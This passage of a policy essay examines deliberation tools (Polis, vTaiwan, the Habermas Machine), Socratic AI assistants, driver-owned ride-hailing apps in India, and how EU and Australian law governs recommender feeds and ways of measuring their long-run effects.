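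vTaiwan says that it discussed 26 issues between 2015 and 2018 and that 80% led to decisive government action, as Democracy Technologies reports. This is the strongest record of decisions following from any tool in this section, but it is the organisers' own figure, and it doesn't show that the government would have acted differently without the consultation. The organisers also chose issues with an online side, such as Uber, on which ordinary lawmaking had stalled. And officials from the responsible agencies had to take part, which software alone can't bring about.

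Someone still has the power to frame the questions in a Polis conversation. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, examined 119 Polis conversations, half of them with more than 332 participants, and found that the organiser and the software both influence the result.

- **The organiser** typically wrote 23 statements before anyone voted. In 59 of the 115 conversations with a known policy, new statements stayed hidden until the organiser approved them, and participants never learned whether theirs had been accepted.
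- **The software** decides which statement comes next. If ten people have voted on each of two otherwise similar statements, one that all ten accepted is 121 times as likely to appear next as one that all ten rejected.
- **The report** always divides people into between two and five groups, so it can't find that everyone belongs to one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations.

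About 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than their author had more agreement than disagreement. Some of this apparent consensus may come from the software, which rarely shows an unpopular statement again. Gelauff suggests testing this by comparing conversations from March 2025 to July 2026, when a bug gave all statements equal priority, with conversations from other periods.

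People disagreed with the organisers' opening statements in 29% of votes, compared with 17% for statements by other participants, so the organisers do not seem to have simply chosen statements that most people would agree with. Because Polis is open source and organisers can publish the votes, outsiders can check an analysis, as Gelauff did, which they can't do with a commercial feed.

### The Habermas Machine

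Polis can count votes on a statement but can't write a better one. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system that tries to. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It works as follows:

1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
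2. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second predicts how each person would rank them, and the system holds a simulated election to select the best.
3. The participants rank the selected statements and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system uses the criticisms to draft new statements, and the participants rank those.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly recruited online. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a participant who had been trained and promised a bonus for writing popular ones. The groups preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time. This is a modest result, since the human mediators weren't professionals.

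Tessler and colleagues also found that people's opinions moved closer together. They measured agreement as the majority's share minus the minority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 percentage points (80 minus 20). Agreement rose by about eight points on average. It did not rise among 372 people who only read and rated one another's opinions, so exposure to other views can't explain the result. But groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the procedure may matter more than whether a person or an algorithm writes the statement.

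The system didn't just repeat the majority view. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

Tessler and colleagues then held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. After three one-hour sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the system can't check facts, so a group could agree on something false. The assembly was an experiment and had no authority over policy.

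Later work gives reasons for caution. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three allocated money to charities, with or without an AI that joined their conversation. Participants rated how heard they felt at 4.5 without the AI and 4.4 with it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which 1,850 Germans were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it, especially if they already distrusted AI. If AI facilitation keeps sceptics away, the people who remain could reach agreement but represent the public less well.

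Approval of a statement is also a limited measure of agency. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites the critic Volpe, who argues that a system designed to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. The paper concludes that participants must be able to trace how the system used their words, and to contest and change the result. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a reasonable defence of the statements, but participants still can't see why the model predicted they would prefer one draft to another. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 follow-up, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, warns that such predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, whose views would then count for less.

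Time is another obstacle. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, whereas human mediators need minutes, but drafting is rarely the slow part of public decisions. The follow-up describes how American patients, doctors and advocates helped redesign the formula for allocating donated kidneys. Patients and doctors widely praised the new formula, which weighs ten variables, but the process took 20 years. AI might shorten the rounds of comment, but people would still have to read the proposals and think about them.

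*Habermolt* (2026) proposes to save that effort by having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would let more people be represented but defeat much of the purpose of deliberation. A resident whose AI agreed to the low wall has not heard the landowners' reasons or had to explain her own.

### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a similar dilemma for individuals. People may be unable to cope with the number and complexity of their decisions without AI, but if they use it, they may follow its suggestions until they end up living by what he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes AI assistants modelled on Socrates, which ask questions that help people reach their own judgements.

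Suppose a woman asks whether to take a job in another city. A Socratic assistant might ask what she would miss most, what could make her regret moving, and whether she could try it for six months, while an ordinary one might recommend the job and list its advantages. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes a Socratic assistant built for lessons on climate change. It presses students for evidence, raises viewpoints they have missed and asks them to compare options against stated criteria, but will not decide for them.

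Defenders of nudging might object that questions steer people too, since every choice has to be presented somehow. Koralus answers that an unplanned influence differs from a designed one, just as a city whose streets grew up gradually differs from one that planners laid out. He also points out that many ways of wording a choice lead to the same results.

This doesn't fully answer the objection to his proposal, because a company would design the questions. An assistant that asks first about salary may lead the woman to a different decision from one that asks first about her parents. If millions of people use the same assistant, they will also tend to overlook the same things. Koralus wants truth-seeking to be decentralised for this sort of reason, and that would require assistants from different sources that ask different questions.

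The evidence so far is mostly about learning. The GPT-4 tutor that gave hints, for example, did less harm than the ordinary chat interface. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from assistants that instructors designed for their own courses, and in 19 classes these coached students without giving away answers. But other classes used assistants that explained concepts or helped students revise, so the benefit can't be attributed to the questions alone. Better learning is also only indirect evidence about agency. Researchers could test Koralus's claim by asking people who made real decisions with each type of assistant whether, a year later, those decisions still seemed their own.

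Users may not want an assistant to ask them questions. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, most people with access to an AI mainly asked it for answers. Someone choosing a washing machine would have good reason to do the same. Questions seem most useful for decisions that depend on a person's own values, and an assistant could let users choose between questions and advice.

### A ride-hailing app with a drivers' union behind it

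Lempert's Levelers scenario also depends on who owns the platforms through which people find work. India's ride-hailing market is a partial test of this. According to an article on Magzter, auto-rickshaw drivers in Bengaluru complained that platforms took a large commission and that algorithms dictated their fares. In November 2022 their union helped launch a rival app, Namma Yatri, with the technology company Juspay.

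Namma Yatri charges drivers a small fee instead of a commission. Soha's *Startup châu Á 4 năm tuổi đang làm chấn động*, which relays a report by Rest of World, says auto-rickshaw drivers in most states pay 25 rupees a day for unlimited trips. Cab platforms have generally taken 20–40% of fares, according to Outlook Business' *Ola Drivers Can Now Keep 100% Fare Under Zero Commission Model*. A driver who collects 1,000 rupees in a day would pay Namma Yatri 25 rupees, compared with 250 rupees at a 25% commission.

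The app's total payments are less impressive. By mid-2025, 638,000 drivers had earned more than $175 million through it, or about $270 each since its launch. Most of them must have used it only occasionally or alongside other apps. The total also doesn't show how much more they earned than they would have on a rival platform.

Namma Yatri's head says in Outlook Business' *Will Focus on Markets Not Prioritised by Large Players* that the app's model gives drivers "more earnings, ownership, freedom, and agency". The claim about ownership is doubtful. Juspay spun off Namma Yatri in 2023, and investors including Google and two venture capital firms put in $11 million the next year. Drivers keep their fares, but the company runs the software that matches them with passengers. Prices depend partly on the state government. Namma Yatri launched its cabs under Karnataka's pricing guidelines, and Kannada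 Prabha reported in November 2026 that a minister had announced mandatory meters in Bengaluru for Namma Yatri, Ola and Uber.

Namma Yatri grew from about 89,000 trips a day in 2023 to nearly 190,000. It is still much smaller than its rivals, but they copied its fees. Inc42's *Ola, Uber & The Zero-Commission U-Turn* attributes the rivals' change to competition and growing unrest among drivers, though it doubts that the model can remain profitable. Even drivers who never open Namma Yatri may have benefited from it, because a credible alternative gave them more bargaining power.

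Bharat Taxi, a government-backed cooperative launched in February 2026, goes further by giving drivers ownership, seats on the board and a share of profits, according to Srivastav's *Riding the Bharat wave* (2026). So far it lacks passengers. August figures in IANS's *Bharat Taxi app registers 8.48 lakh drivers, facilitates 11,106 daily rides* (2026) work out to one ride a day for every 76 registered drivers. The drivers' combined earnings were 837 million rupees, or just under 1,000 rupees (roughly $10) each. In May, Srivastav had reported nearly a million rides a month, about three times the August rate, although the two counts may not be comparable. By comparison, Rapido said it had provided more than 30 million rides in the Delhi region in March.

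Bharat Taxi's drivers have more formal control than Namma Yatri's, but a vote on the board does little for a driver who has no passengers. Ownership alone can't easily overcome the increasing returns that help large platforms. Neither service tests the other half of Lempert's idea, because neither is known for an algorithm that helps drivers with different aims agree on fares or how to divide up trips. Parson and colleagues imagined AI negotiating for groups of drivers, and an existing cooperative would be a good place to try it.

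### Who would build them?

Companies often have little to gain from their customers' agency. Parson and colleagues argue that commercial algorithms serve whoever deploys them, and serve users' interests only as far as that requires. If a shopping assistant helps a customer realise that she needs nothing, the company loses a sale. A company that charges a subscription for the assistant has less reason to steer her towards a purchase, but it still gains if she comes to depend on the assistant.

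Competition can change these incentives, as it did when Namma Yatri's rivals gave up commissions. But the rivals copied its fee, which drivers could easily compare, and did not offer drivers seats on their boards. People can't easily tell whether an assistant's questions have improved their judgement, so competition may do less to reward assistants that improve it. Governments, unions and cooperatives have stronger reasons to pay for such tools, although they too may prefer consultations whose results they can ignore.

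Lempert claims that agree-on-decision algorithms are at best necessary for a future like Levelers, not sufficient. The landowners and residents might quickly agree on the low wall, but they would still need a council obliged to build it.

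## Who should control the design, and how can outsiders check its effects?

Unlike the council of the town that had to choose a flood wall, the people who decide what a video feed maximises are not elected. Their decisions affect whose posts people see, which businesses customers find and which opinions spread. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) argues that making such decisions is a way of governing people, so good results alone cannot justify it.

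### What makes power over a feed legitimate?

Lazar uses the term "algorithmic intermediaries" for systems through which people deal with one another, including social media, search engines, online marketplaces and AI assistants. Unlike a telephone line, which carries whatever the callers say, these systems monitor people's dealings and can change them as they happen. If a woman posts that she is looking for work, the ranking affects which of her former colleagues find out, though she and they may never know it had any effect.

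Lazar also separates the means of governing, such as laws or algorithms, from how people use them, for instance to nudge, coerce or pre-empt. The difference matters for agency because a person can break a law against a certain kind of post, risk the penalty, and argue in court that the law is unjust, but she cannot disobey a filter that stops the post from reaching anyone.

He does not want to eliminate this power. He thinks people can exercise it properly if it serves justified ends, they follow legitimate procedures, and they have the authority to use it. Suppose a company secretly demotes hostile posts and most users like the result. The end may be justified, but users had no chance to object and nobody affected authorized the company to do this. Natasha had a similar complaint when the authorities ordered her to go out.

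The harder a service is to leave, the stronger the demand for legitimate procedures should be. One objection to requiring such procedures is that shops arrange their shelves without a mandate, and customers who dislike the arrangement go elsewhere. This objection is good for a service that people can easily leave, but much weaker for one that all of someone's customers or friends use.

Governments can't simply take over either. Lazar thinks algorithmic governance challenges the liberal idea that those in power should justify their rules without taking sides on what makes a good life. Every ranking puts some things ahead of others, so a public authority that chose the order would also be taking sides.

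### Leaving it to companies

Companies know their systems best and can change them quickly. Meta altered Facebook's ranking soon after the 2020 election, whereas the European Union opened an investigation into TikTok in early 2024 and was still issuing preliminary findings in November 2026. If a law prescribed a ranking formula, companies could not correct the formula's mistakes until the law changed.

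The company that knows most about a feed also earns money from the time people spend on it. Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* reports that Meta agreed to pay US$18 billion to settle claims by several American states that it had targeted young users with features designed to keep them engaged, even with harmful content. The settlement does not prove the claims, but it shows that a company can face a large bill for design decisions years after making them, which gives it some reason to be careful. Even so, a company's expertise gives it no authority over people who never agreed to its aims, and it can withdraw voluntary controls whenever it likes.

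### Leaving it to users

Middleware is software from an outside provider that ranks or filters a platform's content for the user. With enough providers, people could choose a ranking without changing platforms.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, works partly like this. Anyone can run a service that collects public posts, sorts them by its own rule and sends Bluesky's app a list of posts to display. A birdwatcher could offer a feed of recent photographs of rare birds, and someone else could offer one that uses bridging ranking. Users can save several of these custom feeds and switch between them.

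Bluesky also runs on an open protocol, a public set of technical rules that lets different companies' software exchange posts, much as email does. In principle, a user can move her account to another provider and keep her followers, which someone leaving Instagram can't do.

These are opportunities for people who want them, but many people may stay with whatever feed they are given, as on X. Bluesky's users may be more willing to try alternatives, since many have already left another network. Even a high rate of switching feeds there would therefore be a poor guide to what Facebook's users would do.

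Individual choice also does little to change the effects on everyone else. In the earlier example, ranking led publishers to raise the share of outrage from 20% to 30% of all posts, and outrage made up 40% of a ranked feed. Suppose publishers respond in proportion to the audience for ranked feeds, and 5% of users switch to an unranked one. Those users see 29.5% outrage instead of 40%, but the other 95% see almost no change because publishers still write for them. If one custom feed became very popular, its owner would hold the kind of power that Lazar thinks needs justifying.

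### What the Digital Services Act requires

Elected lawmakers have a better claim to authority than a company does, and they can deal with effects that no user can change alone. The European Union's Digital Services Act contains four sets of rules that directly concern feed design. The last two apply only to very large services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open |
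|---|---|---|
| Manipulative design (Article 25) | Platforms must not deceive or manipulate users through their interfaces, or otherwise impair free and informed decisions | Practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers |
| Ranking criteria (Article 27) | Platforms must explain the main criteria behind recommendations, why some count more, and any options for changing them | What the ranking does to people over time |
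| Systemic risk (Articles 34 and 35) | Services must assess risks to matters such as mental health, elections and fundamental rights at least once a year, and reduce them | The company makes the first assessment of its own product |
| A feed without profiling (Article 38) | Services must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | The version with profiling can stay the default |

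A service could comply by offering a feed without profiling that shows everyone the most popular videos in the country, rather than videos in chronological order. The feed would stop adapting to each viewer, but it would introduce the popularity loop from Music Lab.

Enforcement has been slow. In December 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest services, fined X €120 million. The breaches included a paid blue tick that misled users about which accounts X had verified. The Commission's cases against TikTok and Meta come closer to the feedback loops themselves:

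- **February 2026.** The Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's design is addictive. As Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, it thinks that rewarding people with new videos as they scroll can put them on "autopilot". TikTok called this "categorically false".
- **July 2026.** It reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook. The features it criticised include infinite scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).
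- **November 2026.** It turned to TikTok's ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a reinforcing loop, in which the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of it the algorithm recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about, for example, sadness or body image.

The November finding concerns whether TikTok assessed and reduced the risk, so the Commission does not have to prove that the feed damaged a particular person's health. That would be much harder because the evidence for the complete loop is thin. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok's owner up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. TikTok says the findings are inaccurate and that it gives users direct control.

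According to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*, the Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they prefer, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would help the viewer who watches disaster videos but does not want more of them, but it would not remove the feedback loop. If the viewer of the cooking-and-boxing feed likes 6% of cooking videos and 5% of boxing videos, a feed that learns only from likes still raises the ratio of cooking to boxing by a factor of 1.2 with each retraining, as it did with finished videos. Regular testing could reveal this if the tests cover many retrainings.

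### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would extend the rule on manipulative design beyond platforms. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal would apply to every business that deals with consumers through an online interface, and would cover practices that the Digital Services Act leaves to consumer law. The Commission could also ban more designs by adding them to a list, without a new law.

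According to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the proposal clarifies that a "transactional decision" includes continuing to use a service. A feed whose design manipulates someone into watching for another hour could then break consumer law even if she buys nothing.

Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) describes a proposed rule for AI agents that make purchases. At first use, the business would have to ask whether the customer wants to confirm every contract, none of them, or only certain types, such as those above a price she sets. She could change her answer at any time. This leaves the decision to delegate with her, though she may stop reading the confirmations after she has seen many of them.

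Cass Sunstein, in Harvard Gazette's *'Lately, my algorithm is trash'*, calls for a legal right not to be manipulated, and the proposal would give consumers something close to it. Such a right covers only part of the problem, because a feed that drifts to 97% cooking may not deceive anyone or exploit any weakness. The proposal is also far from being law, since the European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on it.

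### Australia's choice of feed

Australia has moved faster. Its government published a draft Digital Duty of Care law on 8 September 2026, and parliament passed the final version on 25 November. The law takes effect a year later. Platforms that break it face fines of up to 5% of global turnover or A$109.2 million, whichever is higher.

According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026), platforms must notify new and existing users that they can choose their default feed. They can choose one with personalised recommendations or one that shows only the accounts they follow. The choice is for people over 16, because Australia already bars younger children from having social media accounts.

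The law leaves recommendations on by default. Most of the experts in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* would have preferred them off, but expected that to provoke a fierce backlash from the companies. They also worried that few people would opt out, and analysts said platforms had made the equivalent European option hard to find.

How a platform treats people who ignore the notice can determine which feed most users get. Suppose 60 of every 100 users dismiss it, and the other 40 split in the same proportion as Americans who had a preference in YouGov's 2026 poll, 46 to 26 in favour of a chronological feed. About 26 users then choose the feed of followed accounts. If the 60 who dismissed the notice keep the recommendations, only those 26 get the followed feed. If the 60 get the followed feed instead, about 86 do, though users' opinions are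 the same in both cases.

The law is an exercise of power, so Lazar's standards apply to it too. Parliament debated it in public, and the government dropped a clause that would have let a minister define harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids*. The opposition leader still called the final law an attack on free speech, and the industry group DIGI said it was rushed and too vague. These objections are stronger against the duties to protect people from broadly defined harmful content than against the choice of feed, which each user makes.

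That suggests dividing the authority. Users have the best claim to decide what their own feeds are for, and companies are better placed to work out how to serve that purpose. Rules about effects on other people, or about defaults that most users will never change, need a public decision that people can later reverse. Such a decision needs evidence about what the systems do over many years.

### Five ways to detect a long-run effect

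*Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why this evidence is hard to get. Companies develop and test the parts of a system separately, people and the system change each other, outsiders do not know how the system works, and frequent updates make it unclear which version a study tested. No single method overcomes all these problems.

| Method | Loop it can detect | What it misses |
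|---|---|---|
| Long-running holdout group | Changes in a person's own habits, tastes or skills | Changes in what publishers make, which reach both groups |
| Staggered regional launch | Adaptation by publishers and communities within a region | Effects that cross borders or take longer than the gap between launches |
| Outside audit with test accounts | How the system responds to behaviour | What real people think, want or do next |
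| Simulation | The whole loop over many years, even for designs nobody has released | Whatever the programmers left out or got wrong |
| Researchers' access to data | Patterns in real feeds and networks over time | What would have happened under another design |

A company can keep a random 1% of users, called a holdout group, on the old version of its feed for years. Comparing them with other users would distinguish the two cases in the earlier example, where each session moved a viewer's opinion by 0.1 points. After 100 sessions, the total change is 1 point if 10% of the accumulated change fades each session, and 6.3 points if only 1% does.

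The company also has to keep track of the people who leave. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied with a new feed and 20 of the dissatisfied ones quit, a survey of the remaining 80 will find 75% satisfied. The feed will seem to have improved, but the percentage rose only because dissatisfied users left.

A company can stagger a launch by introducing a ranking in some regions a year before the others. Suppose the share of news stories expressing outrage rises from 20% to 28% in the early regions and from 21% to 23% in the regions still waiting. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 6 percentage points. Randomising individual readers would miss most of such a change. But if outrage rose in the waiting regions partly because their newspapers copied those in the early regions, the 6-point estimate is too low.

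Australia could use its new law in this way. If the notices went out region by region, in random order and several months apart, researchers could compare regions where many people had already switched with regions where few had. They would learn more about local networks than about international publishers, because Australians are a small part of those publishers' audience.

An outsider can audit a feed by creating two identical test accounts, having one linger on weight-loss videos, and counting what each account is shown over 500 videos. She can then reverse that account's behaviour and count how many more videos it takes for the two feeds to match again. The second count would test the Commission's claim that pressing "not interested" may not be enough to change a TikTok feed. It would show whether the feed recovers, but not whether the videos harmed a real user's body image.

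Such accounts are fake, which raises legal and privacy questions. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) lists "sock puppet identities" among the Australian bill's provisions on research. Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* reports that DIGI objects to the regulator's power to use fake accounts. An account that only watches public videos seems much easier to defend than one that joins private conversations.

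**Simulation.** Ionescu and colleagues propose drawing a system as a diagram of data flows. Each filter, ranking or prediction is a step that takes in data and passes on a result. The diagram also includes users, producers and society, because their reactions change the later data. Researchers can turn the diagram into a program and run it with different designs. The case study is a system that recommends schools based on forecasts. Parents who see a forecast that a school will be full may apply elsewhere and leave it with empty places. The diagram makes assumptions visible, so critics can dispute them, but it can't show how often parents actually react to a forecast.

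Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large services to study systemic risks, including, since October 2025, non-public data. Researchers could use these data to check whether publishers changed their writing after a ranking changed. Emily Weinstein says in the Harvard Gazette that personalised feeds differ so much that researchers struggle to capture their effects. Records of each person's feed would help, because researchers could look for large effects on a few people that an average would hide.

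Researchers cannot tell from logs what the same people would have done with a different feed, and they still depend on companies to cooperate. The European Commission fined X partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data.

### The timing problem

A system is easiest to change when it is new, but that is also when its long-run effects are hardest to see. By the time they are clear, users have built up networks, publishers have adapted and the company depends on the revenue. This is often called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in 1980.

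Poor measurement makes this worse because it delays the decision and makes the repair take longer. In the earlier comparison using the share rule, an item starts at 55% and a company sets the ranking's response to popularity, *a*, at either 0.9 or 1.1. A regulator who can reliably detect a gap of 5 points between the two settings has to wait 5 rounds, and one who can detect only gaps of 20 points or more has to wait 16. If the company then switches from 1.1 to 0.9, the item needs about 5 rounds to return to 55% in the first case and about 15 in the second.

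Legal delay has the same effect. The Commission has spent more than 30 months investigating TikTok. If each round took a month, the item would have about 97% after 30 months.

The Digital Services Act requires very large services to assess risks before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on them. Australian platforms will have to notify the regulator before making significant changes that could create new risks, as Goel (2026) reports in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*. Both rules apply while a design is still easy to change, but at that stage the company and the regulator can only predict its effects.

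A holdout group would help most, but a company has to create it before the launch. After that, the company can only switch the feature off for people who have already used it, and the X experiment suggests that this may not show what the feature did to them. The company and the regulator could also agree in advance on how large a measured difference would trigger a return to the old version, as the town planned to raise its low wall if the river passed a certain level.

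These precautions cost money and delay useful improvements, and companies update their systems too often to test every change for years. It makes more sense to reserve the precautions for changes to what a ranking maximises, to defaults, and to the data a system learns from, since these stay in place through thousands of smaller updates.
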